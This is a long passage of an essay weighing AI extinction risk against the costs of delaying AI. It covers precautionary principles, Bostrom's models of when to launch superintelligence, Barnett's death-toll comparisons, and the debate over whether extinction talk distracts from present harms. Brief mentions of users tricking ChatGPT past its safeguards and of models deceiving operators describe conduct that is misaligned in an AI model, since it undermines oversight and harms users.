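William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem needs special conditions that don't hold in a wide range of cases. In a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines that $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid that might destroy the Earth. He points out that under Weitzman's original assumptions we should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million. This is fanaticism about losses, and Nordhaus avoids it by treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

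He also looked for fat tails in economic history, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Severe declines were common, especially in poor countries, but the very worst were too rare to produce an infinite result unless η was about 4 or more. Economists normally use lower values, and Weitzman used 2.

Nordhaus's best objection is that the theorem doesn't compare policies. An infinite expected loss gives no reason to choose one policy over another if both leave the worst outcomes equally likely.

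Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to his formal version of them. Those ideas apply to AI more easily than Nordhaus's evidence does, because a history of national recessions and civil wars includes no human extinction. But the argument for preventing extinction doesn't depend on the loss being infinite, since removing even a 0.1% risk is worth trillions of dollars.

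### Precaution on both tracks

Weitzman described his theorem as a "generalized precautionary principle" and asked whether following it literally would freeze all progress. The precautionary principle comes in weak and strong forms. Governments adopted a weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Strong forms require regulation whenever an activity might cause serious harm, and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

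Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the weak form of the precautionary principle is sensible but has little content, and that the strong form contradicts itself. Regulation has risks too, so a rule against taking risks can forbid both acting and not acting. A drug regulator that demands years of tests protects patients from dangerous medicines but keeps useful ones from dying people. Sunstein thinks the strong form seems to offer clear guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

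This objection applies well to AI. A strong precautionary principle would forbid building a system that might kill everyone, but also forbid a ban that might deprive sick people of cures or leave humanity without help against the next pandemic. Bostrom's reversal of the tracks relies on the same point.

Sunstein still supports a narrower form of precaution, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for disasters whose probability nobody can estimate. Under this principle, regulators should pay special attention to the worst outcomes, but also consider what the precautions cost and what new dangers they create.

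Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, gives a more exact version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the uncertain trolley, the worst result of diverting is one death and the worst result of not diverting is N deaths, so maximin says to divert however small p is. As a general rule this is even more extreme than expected value. Gardiner therefore borrows three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls and adds one of his own:

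- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic possibilities.

These conditions keep the principle from ruling out every option, because it applies only when caution has an acceptable worst case. The requirement of realism also excludes Pascal's mugger. But someone still has to decide which threats are realistic, and people who dismiss AI takeover as science fiction will say it isn't one of them.

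Sunstein objects that the condition about gains makes Gardiner's principle almost trivial, because any reasonable rule would recommend caution when people give up little they care about. The principle still has some content because, unlike cost-benefit analysis, it doesn't need a probability. It could therefore support cheap precautions, such as testing AI systems before release, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can estimate the risk of extinction.

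The principle is much harder to apply to a long halt in AI development. A healthy person in a rich country might care little about waiting ten more years for new technology if the alternative is a risk of extinction. But someone with a fatal disease that AI might help to cure could die because of the delay.

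## Would delaying AI cost more lives than it saves?

Halting AI development isn't obviously the safe choice if AI could have saved people who die during the halt. Whether a halt is worthwhile depends on how many deaths AI could prevent among the sick and the old, and on how much safer the delay would make AI. Bostrom attempts this calculation in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

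### An operation for a fatal disease

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a heart bypass. A patient with severe heart disease might have several months to live, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation could kill her at once, but if it works, she gains many healthy years. Whether and when she should have it depends on her attitude to risk and on whether a better surgeon is likely to come along.

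He takes a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, in this case those who already exist. He therefore counts the deaths of 8 billion people but not the loss of all later generations, which in his earlier work outweighed everything else.

His first model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, he assumes that the average person has 40 years left, because people live for about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30. If it cured ageing, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. They would then live for about 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

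(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%.

If success adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing remains uncured, the condition becomes (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit falls to one third. If life after success is twice as good, the earlier limit rises to 98.6% and this one to two thirds.

The 97% figure in Bostrom's table of these limits is the risk at which life expectancy breaks even if those are the only two choices. He captions the table "Acceptable AI-risk", but he isn't recommending that anyone accept that risk. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and in the online version he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

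The limit is so high partly because the model adds up years of life regardless of who gets them. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. If launching were certain to kill 7.7 billion people and give the other 300 million 1,400 years each, the total would be 420 billion years of life, compared with 320 billion if nobody launches. The launch would pass the test, though almost everyone would call it mass murder. A risk that everybody shares equally is easier to defend, because each person might accept it for her own sake, but the formula gives the same result in both cases.

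It also assumes that people are indifferent to risk. Bostrom points out that few would toss a coin for either twice their remaining years or immediate death. Suppose someone would only just accept the toss for ten times her remaining years. If her attitude to longer lives follows the same pattern, her limit is about 66% instead of 97%. That is still far higher than most estimates of the risk from AI, so this caution alone doesn't defeat the argument.

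### When to operate

A more serious problem is that the heart patient has months to live and the average person has decades. Someone whose disease will kill her in 40 years can reasonably wait if surgeons are improving quickly. Bostrom therefore uses a second model to work out how long to wait.

People die at a yearly rate m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The chance that a launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and shrinks as safety research advances, so that after t years it is

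P(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt),

where r is the rate of safety progress. The expected number of remaining years is then

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t))/m₁.

Everything before the plus sign counts the years people live while they wait. The rest is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. This total is highest if people launch as soon as the risk falls to

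(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. Below that threshold, waiting another year does more harm through ordinary deaths than good through added safety.

The table gives some of Bostrom's results. For the delay before each slash, he values all years equally, and for the one after it, he discounts future years at 3% a year.

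| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now / now | Now / now | Now / never | Now / never |
| 1% | Now / now | Now / now | Now / 29 years | 14 years / 76 years |
| 10% | Now / now | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 / 11.3 years | 13.8 / 15.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 / 7.5 months | 2.6 / 2.6 years | 3.9 / 3.9 years | 4.6 / 4.6 years |

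Both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch, either because waiting achieves little or because the work is soon done. Discounting lengthens the delays because most of the benefit lies centuries away. At 3%, 1,400 years of life are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years about as much as 18. The limit on acceptable risk in the first model then drops from 97% to about 44%. But if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can have the opposite effect, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

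Bostrom then lets the pace of safety research vary. He expects it to speed up once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can test the system itself and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, such a system is five years away and the starting risk is 20%. The best plan is to build it and then hold it back for about nine months. If developers could also build it sooner, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to do so and launch a little over a year from now.

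He also models safety tests that a system can fail. With tests, the right delay depends on the results, so nobody should set a launch date in advance. Testing only helps if the people in charge are willing to stop when a system fails.

### Why the delays are so short

Eight months is a surprisingly short wait when the starting risk is 20%, and it depends on assumptions that are easy to change.

Bostrom's model assumes a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, which would mean 200 million deaths next year. About 62 million people actually die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population, because most people are far from old age. The average person has about 40 years left, but most deaths come towards the end of that time, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. Putting 0.8% into Bostrom's formula lowers the launch threshold from 19% to about 6%. If safety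 improves by 10% a year, reaching that threshold takes about 11 years, or somewhat less after allowing for the ageing of today's population.

The amount of life that success would add matters just as much. If it adds only 20 years, the threshold is again about 6%.

Even people who don't care very much about later generations could want a longer delay. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could accept a delay of about 11 years, because life expectancy changes slowly around the launch date that maximizes it.

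| Starting risk 20%, safety improving by 10% a year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic model | 8 months | 19% |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 15% |
| Success adds only 20 years | About 11 years | 6% |
| People die at today's actual rate | Up to 11 years | 6% |
| People give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations | About 11 years | 6% |

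These changes turn an argument for launching within a year into an argument for a decade of safety research, even if AI is no more dangerous than Bostrom assumes, though none of them shows that AI developers should wait forever.

The best delay also differs from person to person. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying this year would want to launch once the risk fell to about 32%. A 30-year-old with a 0.1% chance should still prefer to wait even when the risk is 1%. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people, and that a government that gave priority to the worst off would therefore choose a shorter delay.

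### More deaths than a great war

Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but he would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die.

Even at the current death rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year pause, several times as many as both world wars killed. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, the pause would save lives overall only if it lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than about 7.8 percentage points, or about 0.8 points per year of delay. This assumes that each percentage point of risk corresponds to 80 million expected deaths.

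The comparison with a war depends on radical life extension. Wars kill many young people, whereas most of those who die during a pause will be old. If AI could give each of them ten more years but couldn't stop ageing, they would lose 6.2 billion years of life because of the pause. The people now alive would lose about 320 billion years to extinction, so the pause would need to lower the risk of extinction by only about two percentage points to make up for the loss.

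Barnett doubts that a pause would achieve even that. He thinks the risk of extinction is very low, and that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. This is a good argument about failures that people survive and can fix, but it applies much less to a failure that kills everyone, because developers would need warning signs beforehand from smaller accidents or tests.

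The rule that a pause must lower the risk by about a point for each year of delay looks worse if governments apply it repeatedly. If they accepted a 1% risk of extinction every year in return for faster progress, humanity's chance of lasting a century would be

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

Barnett could reply that superintelligence is a single gamble, because once it had cured ageing, nobody would need to take another. Someone who counts only existing people could reply, more harshly, that almost all of them will be dead in a century without AI, so a 37% chance of still being alive is an improvement. But anyone who wants there to be people in the 22nd century has strong reason to reject a policy that will probably end the species.

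### Growth against extinction

A pause would postpone other benefits besides longer lives. In a 2024 paper that Bostrom summarises, Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 5 units, and each year of AI-driven growth adds 0.1 units but carries a 1% risk of extinction. At the start, people risk 1% of 5 units, or 0.05, to gain 0.1, so they should run the AI. If the yearly gain stays at 0.1, they should stop when a year of life is worth 10 units, because the expected loss then equals the gain. That takes 50 years, by which time the total risk of extinction is about 39%.

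Now suppose that a year of life can never be worth more than 6 units, however high a person's income, and that each year's gain is about a tenth smaller than the last. People should then stop after about six years, at a total risk of about 6%, because those who are already comfortable have little reason to risk their lives to become richer.

Jones also finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra money does. The case for speed is therefore much stronger if AI will cure ageing than if it will mainly make people rich.

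### Slowing only the dangerous systems

All these models treat AI as one thing that developers either launch or hold back. A commenter on *the costs of caution* argues that governments can slow large language models without delaying progress in medicine, robotics and self-driving cars, if the danger comes from language models and the progress comes from other systems. The commenter concedes that the separation isn't perfect, since a language model might automate medical research.

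One reader of Barnett's essay suggested speeding up tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing language models. Barnett answered that general systems are dangerous for the same reason they are useful. He argued that general-purpose AI workers would do far more for health, because medicine needs factories, equipment and distribution as well as discoveries. He says more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners depended on large plants for liquefying helium.

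He is probably right that specialised tools can't do everything a superintelligence could, but they don't need to for a delay to be worthwhile. If they could prevent half of the deaths that a superintelligence would, a ten-year halt to more powerful systems would lead to 310 million additional deaths instead of 620 million. The halt would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about four percentage points. Governments could also let companies keep using the general systems they already have.

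Medical progress from any source reduces the harm of delaying AI. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Most people now alive could then expect to survive a 50-year delay, which would be no worse for them than a delay of under ten years is now. He thinks AI systems short of superintelligence are unlikely to lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach billions of patients. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though it could change his answer by decades.

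### Pauses that never end

A pause could also last much longer than intended. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, which markets would be slow to rebuild after a pause. The essay calls never developing superintelligence a worse fate than a moderate existential risk.

On Bostrom's assumptions, even a small chance of this matters. Take a pause that cuts the risk from 20% to 10%, and ignore the people who die while it lasts. Launching now gives 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years. If the pause has a probability q of becoming permanent, it gives

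(1 − q) × 0.9 × 1,400 + q × 40 = 1,260 − 1,220q.

The pause is then better only if q is below about 11%. This result again depends on counting only existing people and expecting them to live for 1,400 years. A permanent pause would leave today's population to die of old age, but unlike extinction it could be reversed, because their descendants could lift the ban if they found a safe way to build superintelligence.

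Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. Developers might move to countries with weaker rules, or governments might exempt military projects. Faster chips could accumulate during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended. An early pause might also seem pointless in hindsight, making people unwilling to stop later, when stopping would do more good.

Bostrom considers it safer for a company in the lead to slow down voluntarily, because its pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. But this also limits the pause to the length of the company's lead, which he puts at only a few months, while the delays in his tables often run to several years. Pauses that long would need agreements between companies or governments.

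### What would people choose?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects more to Bostrom's omission of future generations than to his arithmetic. Bostrom can say that he only worked out what one moral view implies, but Häggström still holds him responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first and leaving the other half for later work.

He mainly objects that the models measure how long and how well people live instead of what they want. Many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, but only for relatives who are already alive. He suggests that this concern roughly cancels out, because grandparents would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake while the young would accept a faster launch for their parents and grandparents.

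Häggström guesses, without citing a survey, that the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. He takes this to show that life stays precious after 70, but it also bears on Häggström's guess. Patients who won't trade more than a month for excellent health may not want to stake all their remaining time on a cure for ageing.

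One could answer that people are confused and would, on reflection, want the choices that come out best in Bostrom's models. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he does reject taking a 95% risk of killing everyone to give people longer lives.

He wants informed consent instead. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, since someone would always refuse, so he proposes the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery analogy is weakest here, because a heart patient decides about her own operation, whereas a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

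A majority vote would still leave a minority facing a risk they had refused, or waiting for a cure they had voted for. The result would also depend on the options voters were given. Many people who would reject a 20% risk of extinction if the alternative was a 6% risk in 11 years might accept it if the alternative was no superintelligence at all.

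## Does concern about extinction draw attention from harms AI does now?

Slowing AI down could lead to deaths by delaying its benefits. Critics of the extinction debate think that talk of a future catastrophe takes attention and money away from people whom AI harms today. This second harm may be happening already, even if nobody slows AI down. Foot put a workman on the side track when she wrote her case, but whether extinction talk leaves anyone worse off is a factual question, and researchers have started to test it.

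### The critics' case

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the biases and environmental impact of large language models. The paper's four listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter's priorities. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, argues that AI's harms are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems.

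PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists the dangers that four critics of the letter considered more pressing. They said that companies exploit workers and take other people's data to build products that profit a handful of firms. They also said that synthetic media reproduce oppression and make it harder to know what is true, and that power is becoming concentrated in a few hands, which deepens inequality. The four supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but thought that fearmongering overshadowed them. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the Future of Life Institute answered that it did care about present harms, including discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage.

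Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, make a similar complaint in a medical ethics journal. They say that extinction makes headlines and so diverts attention from harms that are already happening:

- Algorithms discriminate in hiring, policing and sentencing. In one preliminary study, the language model GPT-4 recommended different treatments depending on a patient's race or gender.
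- Language models invent facts. An American court fined a lawyer $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.
- AI-generated work displaces human artists and writers.
- Deepfakes and other misinformation can mislead voters.
- AI tools help hackers and companies get at people's private data.

Jecker and colleagues want to keep extinction on the agenda, but they ask for a "wide-angle lens" that also takes in present harms, AI's benefits and other threats to humanity. They find it inconsistent to halt AI because of the risk of extinction while doing little about nuclear weapons or drug-resistant germs.

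The campaign group AlgorithmWatch investigates issues such as chatbots' errors about German regional elections and the conditions of workers who train AI. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that work on present harms and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. But they think longtermism prevents this, because it makes any harm to people now look trivial beside the loss of all future generations.

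None of this shows that attention to extinction comes at the expense of anything else. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, argue that it does. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. If extinction becomes a "global priority", as a statement by leading AI scientists and executives had just demanded, something else must get lower priority. They consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, whereas biased decisions and mass surveillance are well documented.

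The critics therefore make three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that talk of extinction draws public attention away from present harms, that it diverts money and lawmakers' effort from them, and that it benefits the companies responsible for them.

### Do readers stop worrying about present harms?

The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not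 affect the result.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the second and third studies, they also rated how likely the harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table gives the average difference between people who read the extinction headlines and people who read none.

| What participants rated | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
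|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*\* Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.*

If extinction headlines distracted readers from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, in the second study, where readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants in every group of the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

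These experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias. They are a weaker test of the critics' main worry, because participants saw five headlines once, while newspaper readers have seen such headlines for years. The main ratings also let participants give every harm a ten, whereas editors and legislators have limited space and time and must choose which harms to address.

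Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains why concern about extinction could either reduce or increase the attention editors and legislators give to present harms such as bias. If interest in AI's dangers is fixed, more attention to extinction means less for bias. But alarm about extinction might increase interest in AI's dangers generally, and some of that interest could go to bias. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories a month on the dangers of AI, eight of them about present harms. After a year of alarm about extinction, it runs thirty a month, twelve of them about present harms. Their share has fallen from 80% to 40%, which looks like distraction, but the newspaper runs four more of them each month.

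Häggström cites two early studies suggesting that concern about extinction increases concern about present harms. In Friedrich's experiment, people who had read about AI safety were more supportive of work on present harms. Grunewald found that attention to present harms, and funding for work on them, grew over the rest of 2023 after that spring's open letters. As Häggström says, too much else was happening to be sure of the cause. Millions of people had just started using ChatGPT, and interest in its everyday failings might have grown even faster without the extinction debate.

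Jecker and colleagues themselves cite a 2023 poll by the journal *Nature* of 1,600 scientists about AI tools in research. Most worried about near-term problems, and 58% said the tools could entrench bias. The poll covered AI's use in science rather than in society, but it suggests that scientists were still paying attention to those problems despite the year's headlines about extinction.

### Where the money and the laws go

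AlgorithmWatch's evidence on funding is a 2023 count of $336 million for AI safety research from one foundation, Open Philanthropy. Funders have since expanded. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that the philanthropic adviser Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, and that another funder, Macroscopic Ventures, planned to donate $100 million in 2026. These totals may include causes other than AI safety.

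Whether funding for AI safety research takes money from other work depends on what the donors would have funded instead, so large sums alone don't show a loss. If a donor who gives $10 million to AI safety would otherwise have given $9 million to fight malaria and $1 million to study biased algorithms, research on bias has lost $1 million. It has lost nothing if she would have given the full $10 million to fight malaria.

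Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funds both AI safety research and malaria prevention, although critics of effective altruism, the movement behind much of the funding for AI safety, have asked why anyone who expects AI to cause human extinction would still pay for bed nets. Manifund reports that in August 2026 Coefficient Giving made its largest grant ever to the Against Malaria Foundation. Malaria grants don't help someone whom an algorithm has wrongly turned down for a job, however. In Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach say that research on harmful uses of today's AI is much harder to fund than research on extinction, "if not impossible". They give no figures, but their complaint is more precise than the claim that safety research takes money from present problems.

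Lawmakers have continued to address present harms. In September 2023, less than four months after the statement on extinction, members of Congress wrote to nine AI companies about the pay and conditions of the workers who label their data (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies*, 2023). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) gives two more examples. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI addressed bias, fraud and lost jobs, although President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

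A single law can also cover both kinds of harm. The European Union's AI Act sets rules for hiring software and further rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. But regulators must still decide how to divide their staff between the two, and limited attention matters most in that decision.

AlgorithmWatch also points to influence inside government. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about extinction had access to an important senator, but it is evidence of distraction only if Heinrich neglected present harms as a result.

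Some policies meant to prevent extinction can make present harms harder to address. Richards and colleagues observe that a ban on publishing advanced AI models might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but would make it harder for outsiders to inspect models and for small companies to compete with large ones. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some such trade-offs. For example, removing racist material from training data may do nothing to stop an AI from seeking power.

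### Who gains from talk of extinction?

Kaspersen and Wallach ask the reader to imagine a billionaire who has invested in a technology that does harm now and might one day wipe out humanity. He fears that governments will regulate the present harms and cut his profits, so he pays for research on the distant danger. The public then believes that somebody is dealing with the big problem and worries less about the small ones.

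*Views on AI aren’t binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes several ways AI companies could benefit from warnings of extinction. The warnings imply that a company's product is extremely powerful, which attracts investors and recruits, and they make executives look responsible. They may also lead to rules that only large firms can afford to follow. When the heads of the leading labs signed the 2023 statement on extinction, Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute, called it "self-serving hype" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*.

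Loi and colleagues argue that extinction is a convenient risk for a company because it costs nothing in the near term. Either the company's AI stays under control and the profits continue, or everyone dies and profits no longer matter. But this overlooks that governments might impose a pause or a ban if they believed the warning, which would cost AI companies far more than an audit of their hiring software.

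Swoboda and colleagues examine the company-interest argument by asking whether each supposed effect exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear does. Industries with dangerous products, such as tobacco, have usually played down the dangers. In 2024 whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks, which would be a strange thing to do if the company profited from alarm.

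Swoboda and colleagues also have a stake in the debate, since one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Their examples show that companies don't consistently promote fear of extinction. A company could still promote it when that benefits the company, for instance by warning senators about superintelligence while resisting a lawsuit over copyright.

People at large technology companies have also argued the other side. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved our full attention and was sceptical of speculation about future systems. A vice president at Google co-wrote the *Noema* essay. If a financial interest discredits warnings about extinction, it should also discredit these dismissals.

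The evidence from 2026 is also mixed. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives, which hardly promoted the company. But Ball's complaint about that episode, that journalists let people in the industry define the problem, resembles what the critics said three years earlier. Coefficient Giving evidently wants to avoid conflicts of interest. Manifund explains that its support for the malaria charity includes company shares, and that this arrangement keeps its funding of AI policy independent of any stake in the companies that policy would affect.

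A warning may be true even if a company benefits from it. A vaccine manufacturer profits when people fear an epidemic, but the epidemic may be real, so it makes sense to look for evidence from people who don't sell vaccines. Jecker and colleagues similarly argue that companies with money at stake in AI should not lead the debate about its ethics. This is a reason to fund independent research on extinction as well as on bias.

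### What people attend to and what ought to come first

"Extinction talk distracts from present harms" can be a causal claim, that people would do more about present harms if they heard less about extinction, or a claim about priorities, that people ought to deal with present harms first. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments bear only on the causal claim.

Suppose a regulator has 40 people checking hiring software. Parliament, alarmed about extinction, pays for 40 more, and the regulator assigns 10 of them to hiring software and 30 to extinction risk. More people now work on present harms than before, so the regulator has not been distracted from them. Someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy can still object that the other 30 are wasting their time. Now suppose parliament refuses the money, and the regulator moves 10 people from hiring software to extinction risk. This does take attention from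 present harms, but it may be the right decision if the danger is serious enough.

Häggström thinks the core issue is whether the risk is real. The AI critic Meredith Whittaker calls it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and if she is right, money spent on preventing it is wasted. Häggström complains that critics who want less talk of extinction rarely explain why the arguments for the risk fail. He speculates about psychological reasons for this omission, but we can't infer from those reasons that the critics are wrong, just as we can't infer from a company's motives that its warnings are false.

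Agreeing on the probability would settle less than he suggests. Bristow and colleagues note that people who worry about extinction tend to have utilitarian values and want to protect the greatest number, including future generations. People who work on present harms tend to care more about those who are already badly off. Two people could agree that the risk is 1% and still disagree about what to fund, because one of them thinks a society should first stop mistreating its poorest members.

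Loi and colleagues' objection to longtermism has less force against a case for reducing extinction risk that counts only people alive today. Even then, where the next million dollars should go depends on more than the size of the problem. If safety researchers already have more money than they can use well, the million may do more good in an office that investigates biased hiring.

Foot's distinction between injuring people and failing to help them is another reason to prioritize present harms. A court that uses a biased program to set sentences itself injures the people it sentences, like the driver of the tram. On Foot's view, its duty to stop is stricter than its duty to help prevent a catastrophe that somebody else might cause. The court can usually meet that stricter duty without taking money from safety research, because it only has to stop using the program. The distinction helps less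 when a donor who has harmed nobody is choosing between two ways to help.

### Two camps or many?

Bristow and colleagues call it a false binary to divide the debate about priorities, as people often do, between AI ethics, which deals with present harms, and AI safety, which deals with extinction. People's views also vary on other questions, such as whether AI progress will continue, whether companies should publish their models and how much power those companies should have, and few people fit either stereotype on every point. Members of both camps want regulation, distrust companies' promises and support many of the same policies. Geoffrey Hinton considers the loss of human control a more serious threat than discrimination, but says that discrimination needs urgent attention too.

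Häggström sees people concerned about AI's present harms and people concerned about extinction as natural allies against those who want few restrictions on AI development. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote soon after ChatGPT's release that users had tricked it into producing racist slurs and instructions for making drugs, although OpenAI had tried to prevent both. Someone who wants less racist AI and someone who fears that AI will kill us therefore have the same problem, because companies can't reliably control what they build.

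Work on present harms could also reduce the risk of extinction. Loi and colleagues describe a scenario in which violations of human rights weaken democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and humanity then can't deal with threats to its survival. They think this is about as plausible as an AI takeover and complain that longtermists give it much less attention. They don't estimate how likely each step is, so their scenario is as speculative as the ones they criticise.

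The overlap is a good reason to start with measures that both groups want, such as independent testing before release. The same testers could check a model for racial bias and for a tendency to deceive its operators. The overlap doesn't help a government decide whether companies may publish their most capable models, because publication would help outsiders study present harms but could also increase the risk of losing control.

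## May anyone be exposed to risk, or harmed, to reduce the overall danger?

A government that lets companies release dangerous models exposes people to a risk they haven't accepted. If it forbids the release, it has to use force against anyone who disobeys. Comparing death tolls doesn't settle whether anyone has the right to impose that risk or use that force.

### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström's paper on the ethics of risking everything opens with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed by the delay, asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would say no, because the jump would save only five minutes and carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four of you.

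Writing in August 2025, he compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release a model called GPT-5. Both men have a harmless aim. In both cases, the worst outcome is also far worse than the intended one is good. But Häggström sees three differences:

- You know the odds of a crash, but nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model.
- Much more is at stake with AI, both in what it could do for people and in the 8 billion lives it could end.
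- The driver asks his passengers first, whereas Altman has asked few of the people he may endanger, or none.

Häggström thinks that all three differences give Altman a stronger duty to hold back than the driver has. This is clearest for the missing permission and less clear for the higher stakes, because they include larger benefits. If a passenger has 40 years left to live, a 1% risk of death shortens her life by 0.4 years on average, or about 146 days. Five minutes is far too little in return, but an extra year of life would be more than enough, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could add centuries. The taxi case is therefore a good argument against risking lives for a slightly better chatbot, but a weaker one against risking them for a cure for ageing.

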